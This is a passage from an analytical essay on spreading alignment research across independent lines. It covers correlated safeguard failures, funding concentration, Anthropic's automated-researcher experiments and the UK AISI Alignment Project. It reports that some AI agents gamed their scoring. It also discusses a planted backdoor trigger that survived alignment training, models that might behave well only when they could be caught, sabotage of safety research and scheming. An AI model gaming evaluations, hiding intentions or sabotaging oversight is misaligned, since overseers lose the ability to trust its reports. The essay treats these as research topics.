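The numbered argument for many bets depends on one line of research succeeding completely. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are instead increasingly adopting defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after deployment.

Correlation affects these two strategies very differently. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. Dung and Mai point out that if they always fail together, ten are no better than one. Much weaker correlation still greatly raises the risk. If there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats all ten, and each still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if they were independent.

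If the same 1% common cause applies to ten research lines, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 40.1% to 40.0%. Most of the lines would have failed anyway for separate reasons, so a common cause has to be quite likely before it matters much. Layered safeguards are more vulnerable because their reliability comes from multiplying small chances of failure, and even an unlikely common cause can remove most of that benefit.

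Correlation can even help when several lines have to succeed. Suppose developers need at least three working layers, and ten lines each have a 5% chance of producing one in time. If the lines are independent, the chance of getting three is only 1.2%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 5%. But a partial method should be easier to produce than a complete solution, and a higher chance per line can reverse this result. At 30% per line, the chance of getting three layers is 62% if the lines are independent and 30% if they are perfectly correlated.

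These numbers should not reassure anyone about real systems. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that alignment researchers cannot calculate a comparable figure because they lack records of past failure rates and a workable list of the ways a system could fail. An AI might also search for weaknesses deliberately. In a discussion of *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, an article for which Dung gave an interview, one reader objected that an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. If so, safeguards that look independent in ordinary tests may fail together against such an AI.

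Defence in depth does support a more cooperative view of research, in which approaches need not compete. One commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that every rigorous approach adds some safety. If so, a second method is still worth having after the first one works. Another participant compared the approaches to digging a tunnel from both ends, and expected some of them to meet eventually.

But adding a method does not always add safety. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering, especially when developers combine it with training, could teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest. That would weaken other safeguards too. Extra methods also cost money and reduce performance. Partial safety may also not be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use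 a system millions of times. One failure per million uses means a thousand failures in a billion uses.

### Why separate teams may share assumptions

Separate teams can make the same mistakes if they have learned from the same people, tested their ideas on the same models or applied to the same funder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about safety checks, which may fail together if they share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption.

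Researchers are working on the weakness that six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques share. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts research agendas by which of 13 core problems they could address. It lists 29 under goals that generalise badly, more than under any other problem. It lists 26 under the risk that a superintelligent AI could fool human supervisors, 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values, and only three under the risk that somebody else deploys an unsafe system first. Agendas that address the same problem can rest on different assumptions, so the 29 on bad generalisation could be well diversified. The counts are rough, since the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects.

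Measurement methods look much less varied. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that 94% of the 2,182 on safety relied on automated metrics. If those metrics miss a kind of failure, many different lines of research could appear to make progress while sharing the same flaw. Silva is mainly concerned with one such gap, the field's neglect of racial harm. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central topic.

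Researchers also study a narrow range of models. *Modelpedia* (2026) extracted findings from papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2025 and showed a strong preference for the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. Those papers cover machine learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment research. But alignment researchers who study the inside of models have a related problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because particular research and commercial interests determine which ones exist. Several alignment methods could therefore work on every familiar model and all fail on a new kind.

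Researchers with different basic assumptions seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This separation may help a research hedge by keeping one field's mistakes from spreading to the other, but it also makes each field less likely to learn from the other's criticism. The study did not measure how varied safety researchers' ideas are.

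Funding is even more concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged that it and its main backer provided much of the field's philanthropic funding, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had supported some of that work in the meantime. Coefficient Giving also supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses have trained more than 4,500 people, so it has some influence over what newcomers learn as well as who gets paid.

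*AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for AI safety at about $400 million, over 70% of the total for the funders listed. Its forecasts for 2026 imply a share of about 56%, because other funders are growing quickly. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice. The funders' decisions are also less independent than their number suggests, since *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of the others.

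Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that grant assessors hedge better in separate organisations than they would in one office. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Lewars concedes that new foundations may add little variety if they hire from the same small pool of people, and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a paid adviser to donors.

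A dominant funder can still choose to back conflicting assumptions. OpenAI granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company gives as one reason that "uncorrelated work" becomes especially important if today's dominant methods do not scale as expected. The fund supports work in fields as different as cryptography, economics and cognitive science. It totals more than £27 million (about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate), roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025.

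Nobody has shown that shared funders, courses or test models have led alignment researchers into the same error. Replacing the researchers with AI systems would not necessarily help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the AI systems' work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice.

### When the shared assumption is true

Lines of research that share an assumption can still be worth funding, because the assumption may be true. If training generalises safely, all six techniques that depend on it doing so could still work, and each new line based on the same assumption raises the chance that at least one will.

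In the earlier illustration, there is a 40% chance that a shared assumption is false and every line fails. If the assumption is true, ten lines have a 58% chance of at least one success, and fifty have a 99% chance. So extra lines help a lot at first, but with fifty, nearly all the remaining risk is that the assumption is false.

Dung and Mai recommend that funders often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses. The table below shows how much reliability is worth giving up. It lists the chance of success at which an independent line, which does not need the assumption, adds exactly as much as one more line that shares the assumption and has an overall 5% chance of success.

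| Lines already relying on the assumption | Assumption 60% likely to be true | Assumption 90% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 0.16% | 1.9% |

The independent line's estimated chance of success should account for whether developers would use the result. If a Scientist AI project had a 6% chance of producing a working system, but developers would accept its lower performance only half the time, its chance of success would be 3%. If the assumption is 60% likely to be true, 3% is slightly too low to justify choosing the project after ten conventional lines, but more than enough after twenty.

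Researchers whose lines share an assumption can also use the same tools and build on each other's results, which may raise each line's chance of success. Suppose that chance rises from 8.3% to 12% in the cases where the assumption is true. Ten such lines then have a 43% chance of at least one success overall, compared with 40% for ten independent lines that give each other no help. Cooperation can therefore make up for correlation in a small portfolio, but not in a large one, because the 60% ceiling still applies.

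A funder therefore needs to estimate how likely the assumption is to be true. For safe generalisation, the evidence that Dung and Mai cite is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, and standard alignment training failed to remove it. But Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained by weaker ones could do better than their supervisors, though not on every task. These results show that safe generalisation is not automatic, but they don't show that it is unattainable. Even a funder who is 90% sure that researchers can achieve it, and who has already backed twenty lines that depend on it, should prefer an independent line with a 4.5% chance of success to another dependent line with a 5% chance.

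## Experiments with AI systems doing research in parallel

Researchers can now give several teams of AI agents the same problem, vary how the teams start, and compare the results within days. Such experiments are useful because nobody can rerun the history of alignment research with its funding spread differently. Anthropic has published two, and their results conflict on whether different starting points help. AI could also shorten the serial steps within each line of research, but most of the evidence for that comes from AI development rather than alignment research.

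### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the weak model was about an eighth the size of the strong one.

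The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student's best accuracy is what it reaches when it trains on correct answers. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and its student's best accuracy is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, could train models and submit predictions for scoring, and could read the findings and code the others posted. Their best method scored 0.97. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

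The comparison with human researchers favors the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their best method may partly overfit the test data. Their methods' performance on tasks they had not worked on is a fairer measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

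Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and that a better technique might have worked. But they warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

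### Giving each agent its own direction

The April experiment also compared two teams that started differently. In one team of nine, each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for looking inside a model or giving some training examples more weight. The agents in the other team received no suggestions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic says the undirected team reached almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.69.

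To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families of method. The families included self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions, and filtering the training data. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. H is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, 3.17 bits if each works in a different family, and 0.76 bits if seven work on self-training and two on another family. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of families, which in these cases is 1, 9 and 1.7 respectively.

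In the undirected team, the entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families, especially self-training. The directed team stayed spread out, so a brief suggestion at the start was apparently enough to keep nine copies of the same model working on different things.

That is encouraging for a funder who wants variety, but the evidence is thin. There was only one team per condition, so luck may explain part of the difference. Because the agents read one another's findings, each team counts as one observation rather than nine. The suggestions may also have helped because they were good ideas, whether or not they differed. A third team whose agents all received the same suggestion would have helped separate these explanations.

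The vagueness seems to have helped. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This supports the premise that nobody knows which lines of research will work until someone has tried them, at least when trying one takes hours.

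Wen and colleagues also prefer agents that diagnose failures over search programs that only rank ideas by score. Such a program might abandon a whole direction after one bad run, much as Zollman's simulated scientists abandoned the better method after unlucky results. An agent can read the training logs, find that a setting was wrong and run the experiment again.

### Ten problems and a different result

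Anthropic's second experiment, from August 2026, points to the opposite conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method it proposed could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that it closed on several public benchmarks.

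The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For seven of the ten, the researchers had 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

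The agents' proposals were very similar. Of the proposals on sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether different starting ideas would help, using the problem of disguised harmful requests. They ran three types of team seven times each. In the first type, all five agents started from the same human idea, in the second each agent started from a different one, and in the third there was no human idea. All three types did about equally well, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead.

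Starting with five different ideas instead of one made the early proposals more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. Entropy began at 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 bits with one, or about 3.7 and 2.8 effective families out of eight. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families.

The two experiments tested slightly different things. In April the agents received vague directions, while in August they received finished proposals that they had to implement before they could abandon them. The tasks and the models also differed. Still, the August result deserves more weight because it is based on 21 runs, compared with two in April. Together, the results suggest that different starting points sometimes keep a team's ideas varied, but that a funder should not count on this.

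Diversity also had no clear relationship with success. On average, the August teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But average diversity fell only slightly over the whole run, so the drop can hardly explain why progress slowed so much. The early improvements may simply have been the easiest to find.

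Forcing agents to be original had mixed effects. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues allowed only proposals that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning methods were more novel and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Because there was only one run on each problem, these results mainly show that agents can produce less conventional ideas when required to.

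Extra attempts by the same team eventually stopped helping. In two longer runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a larger model. One team found its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of its next 112 submissions, about half the total, was better.

### Why the agents' ideas converged

The copies of one model may have converged because they share their training, or because they had access to the same survey of published methods. In the August experiment, four other agents compiled such a survey before each run, and all five researchers on a team could read it. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence on one method to that method's dominance in the literature.

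Human researchers read much of the same literature as the agents. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training a model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. On sycophancy and power seeking, AI judges rated the human ideas no more novel than the agents' winning methods. Replacing some of the agents with people might therefore add less variety than a funder would expect.

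The agents may also have converged on similar ideas because they shared a forum and a ranking of every method so far. In one sycophancy run without the forum, the best score was 17.1%, compared with 23.3% with it. Repeated runs under the same conditions vary by more than that, so the forum's value is uncertain. The test also didn't measure the variety of ideas.

Convergence is useful when the score is reliable. On two of the ten problems, the agents began with one training method and switched when another performed better. A funder who starts many lines of research and later concentrates on the promising ones hopes for the same kind of shift. But if the score misses something important, all the agents can converge on the same mistake.

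*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how shared mistakes could add up. For example, ten papers by copies of one AI might each give evidence that the next AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers with sound assumptions bring the chance down to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is still about 10%.

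Sources of such correlation include shared weights, training data and methods, as well as biases that human reviewers have in common. Using models from several developers would therefore address only part of the problem, especially if those models were trained on similar text and use the same papers.

AI mistakes may also be harder to notice than human ones. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

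### Dividing and recombining research

AI agents make many more attempts affordable. A team of nine agents working around the clock would cost about $1.8 million a year at the April experiment's prices, so the Alignment Project's $36 million would fund about twenty such teams for a year. Work on larger models would cost much more, since each agent in the August experiment's week-long runs had its own eight high-end processors.

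Extra researchers, whether people or AI agents, help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results. Repeating the same work adds little, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell contrasts this with a factory, which can at least double its output when its inputs double, because it can do the same thing twice.

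Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for tools that let many researchers work in parallel. It includes software that coordinates teams of agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and could coordinate up to 10,000. The number of agents grows tenfold each year, while the number it can coordinate doubles. After one year it has 10,000 agents and can use them all. After two years it has 100,000 but can use only 40,000. Further spending on agents would then achieve nothing until coordination improved.

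Standard models of AI improving itself leave out this limit. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI does all the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit does not matter. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates, though later than the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, AI might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

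The last two outcomes would give alignment researchers more time, because the limit also applies to work on more powerful AI. But if Yudkowsky was right that AI development is easier to split into parallel tasks than alignment research is, a large supply of cheap AI researchers would speed up AI development more than alignment research, bringing the deadline closer.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating work. Anthropic's experiments did not do this, but they do suggest that small details of coordination matter. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings, and the best one copied every finding into each agent's own workspace for the agent to browse. Searching a shared database by keyword worked less well, because agents found only what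 they already knew to look for.

### Less time per line

If AI speeds up the steps within a line of research, it can reduce the line's minimum serial time, which adding more lines cannot do. Research can move quickly when each step is short. In the April experiment, each agent worked for about 89 hours and a single training run took less than two hours, so an agent could run dozens of experiments one after another in a week.

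Many lines of research also include steps that AI can't shorten as easily. Suppose half of a ten-year line consists of reasoning, coding and analysis, and the other half of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the reasoning, coding and analysis ten times as fast, the line takes 5.5 years, and even if AI makes them instantaneous, it still takes five.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best measurement of how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on a combined index of capability tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times,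 and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

METR is very unsure how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

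AI can help a company's models improve faster by shortening each step or by letting more work happen at once, and the index cannot separate these two effects. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the first effect more directly. It puts the speed-up of serial engineering work at 1.6 times, but the resulting speed-up of AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on computing power.

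Even a modest speed-up would greatly help a line of alignment research if the deadline stayed the same. The table assumes a deadline ten years away and uses the earlier model of a line with five stages averaging six years each.

| Speed of each line | Chance that one line succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.8% | 24% |
| 1.2 times as fast | 5.3% | 42% |
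| 1.4 times as fast | 8.8% | 60% |
| 1.9 times as fast | 21% | 91% |

If AI also speeds up AI development, the deadline will come sooner. At 1.9 times the old pace, a deadline ten years away would arrive in 5.3 years. If alignment research becomes 1.2 times as fast, a line can do 6.3 years' worth of work at the old pace in that time. The chance of success then falls from 2.8% to 0.5% for one line, and from 24% to 4% for ten lines. If alignment research and AI development speed up equally, the chances do not change.

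Bringing the chance back to 24% would take about sixty independent lines instead of ten. AI agents could make sixty lines affordable, but the lines wouldn't be independent if the agents settled on one or two families of method, as they did in August.

### Research without a clear test

AI has sped up research most clearly on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls these tasks crisp. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard of success, and people systematically misjudge some of them, including deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one.

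Anthropic's agents worked on problems with a score, and their success depended heavily on the choice of score. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a narrower title that limits the claim to failures researchers already know how to describe.

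The August experiment also included a trial closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to find training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If similar trials succeed on other models, a slow stage of development could take only a few days. However, the agent was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

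People also need time to understand what the agents have done. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes three automated research projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. If every major step has to wait for a careful human reading, that reading limits how fast the line of research can progress, however fast the agents work.

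Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. They also hope that better weak-to-strong training will help people train AI systems to work on fuzzier problems.

Progress on crisp tasks may speed up fuzzy ones in other ways too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests using agents to run experiments that test and improve methods of evaluating research, including methods for detecting scheming. Better evaluation could make it safer to give agents work that people find hard to check. Because many lines of research would depend on this work, it would justify several independent attempts.

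Agents would probably be less help in choosing the lines of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists this choice among the important tasks that people find hard to supervise, because it involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

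## Choosing among bets when success is hard to test

People may not be much better than AI agents at choosing lines of research. The numbered argument for many bets depends on someone judging which lines to continue, drop or use. Funders have to decide where to concentrate their money, and a developer eventually has to decide which finished method to rely on. If nobody can tell a working method from one that only appears to work, funding more lines makes it more likely that a solution exists, but may not make it much more likely that anyone uses it.

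Researchers who make AI more capable can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, for now they can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, and these models often state bad intentions openly in their reasoning.

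Repeating a test may not help show whether a model is aligned. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same observations. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model is aligned, and the other is that it is misaligned but behaves well whenever it might get caught. If both predict good behaviour in every test, a researcher who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after ten thousand tests.

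Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. When asked, the models could barely tell the simulated tasks from real use, so it is less likely that they were behaving well just for the test. But Souly and colleagues caution that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught, or for some other trigger.

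### What a passing result is worth

Suppose that one line of research in 20 works. Researchers test every line, and 90% of the working lines pass, but so do 10% of the others. Out of 200 lines, ten work and nine of those pass. Of the 190 that don't work, 19 pass. So of the 28 lines that pass, nine work, or 32%. If only one line in 100 works, 8% of the lines that pass work.

In general, if a share w of lines work, a share a of those pass, and a share f of the others pass, the chance that a pass is right is

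wa / (wa + (1 − w)f)

Reducing false passes helps much more than catching the last few working lines. If one line in 20 works, a test that every working line passed would raise the share of passing lines that work only from 32% to 34%, while cutting false passes from 10% to 1% would raise it to 83%.

Now suppose a developer picks at random among the lines that pass. With n independent lines, the chance of ending up with a working one is

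v × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

where v is the chance that a pass is right and s is the chance that any given line passes, which is 14% with the weaker test.

| Lines funded | At least one works | Developer picks a working line (10% false passes) | Developer picks a working line (1% false passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% | 56% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 78% |

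With the weaker test, lines beyond the twentieth add almost nothing and make false confidence more likely. The chance that a developer relies on a method that passed but doesn't work is 9.5% with one line and 68% with fifty. A developer whose methods all fail the test knows that it has no solution and may hold back, but a developer with a false pass doesn't get that warning.

### How well reviewers rank research

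Funders usually make their first choice before there is anything to test, by ranking proposals. In a second illustration, the true quality of the lines follows a bell curve, and reviewers' scores correlate with quality at r, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guesswork. If a funder backs the highest-scoring of n lines, its expected quality, in standard deviations above the average, is

r × (the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

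The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of a hundred averages 2.51. If reviewers' ratings correlate with true quality at r = 0.6, the top-rated of ten lines therefore has an expected quality of 0.92 standard deviations above the mean. At r = 0.3, the top-rated of a hundred lines has an expected quality of only 0.75, and it would take more than 500 lines to reach 0.92. A funder who receives ten times as many proposals and has the same reviewers skim them could easily end up with a worse choice.

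Nobody has measured r for alignment research. The best evidence on grant review comes from medicine, and researchers disagree about what it means. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. It found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicant's record and institution. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 percentiles and concluded that the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

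Both findings can be right. Average results can differ clearly across thousands of grants even when scores are a poor guide to any single grant. The correlation between scores and quality is also weaker among the top-scoring proposals. If both follow bell curves and r is 0.3 across all proposals, it falls to about 0.15 within the top fifth. Reviewers may therefore be fairly good at rejecting weak proposals and still be close to guessing among strong ones. Funders that can afford only one proposal in ten have to make many choices among strong proposals.

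These studies probably understate how hard the problem is for alignment. They measured success mainly by publications and citations, but influential mistakes get cited too. A funder of alignment research needs to know whether an idea is true of systems that don't exist yet.

Scientists have often been wrong about such questions for a long time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists correct their errors well because their hypotheses are comparatively easy to test, while psychologists have done less well. In alignment, an over-optimistic judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

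Reviewers may also overlook the least conventional ideas. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety work, tries to include early research that is hard to evaluate, but says it generally fails and mostly finds work that could already be a paper.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look that way at first, which suggests that early promise is a poor guide. In 2019, for example, the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the training programme MATS. This supports making small grants to unproven people. But funders remember surprising successes more readily than equally unpromising grants that failed, so the letter is weak evidence about how often such bets succeed.

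### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025, is one of the clearest attempts to fund many different lines of research at once. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund's £27 million averages about £450,000 per project, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

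UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

- *Relevance*: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the Project's aims.
- *Feasibility*: it has clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic schedule and budget.
- *Innovation*: it goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- *Actionability*: it will produce clear, tangible outputs and has a plan for getting them used.
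- *Capacity*: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

A proposal had to pass all five. Each shortlisted team spent several weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor from UK AISI. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, so they could not argue for the teams they had helped.

In the second illustration, a funder picks the 60 highest-scoring of 800 proposals. If reviewers' scores correlated with quality at 0.6, those 60 would include about 16 of the best 40. At 0.3 they would include about eight, and a lottery would include three on average. Even with quite good reviewers, more than half of the best proposals would go unfunded, which is a reason to have several funders or repeated rounds.

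The criteria also favour experiments over research that might need years of thought before it produces anything tangible, because most projects were to last between six and 24 months and teams had to describe their expected outcomes in advance. None of the five criteria covers whether a proposal rests on the same assumption as the others, although a portfolio's value depends heavily on that.

The Project got its variety mainly from the subjects it invited. UK AISI concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, and organised *Our priority research areas* by discipline so that outsiders could find questions they knew how to work on. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm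 designed to have more predictable outcomes. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is working on Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's work on a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

Projects from different disciplines can still depend on the same assumption. Two of the Project's seven expert advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. If useful guarantees turn out to be impossible for real neural networks, lines of research in several branches of mathematics could fail together.

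OpenAI's grant makes up about a fifth of the total. OpenAI wanted a hedge against the failure of today's dominant methods. It also argued that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI had no say over which projects won, because its money went to additional proposals that UK AISI had already vetted. This matters because a company committed to the dominant methods would be poorly placed to judge the alternatives.

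UK AISI monitors the projects closely, but it mostly checks delivery, so a team could meet every milestone while developing a false idea. It pays monthly, after the work is done, based on milestone reports, and assesses a final report against the agreed outcomes. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that teams typically have monthly calls with their sponsors, and that funders may end a grant or ask for some of the money back if a team can't finish. Teams can request more money by submitting a budget and an assessment of its likely impact, but the rules don't guarantee they'll get it, even after a good result.

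A second round would have let the Project put more money into its best lines. The UK government promised one for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published that February. A later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. The notice gives no reason for the change. Some members of the team that ran the Project, including UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, have left to start a nonprofit called Resolution. The 60 teams can't count on the same fund to keep supporting the lines that go well.

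### Testing one line with another

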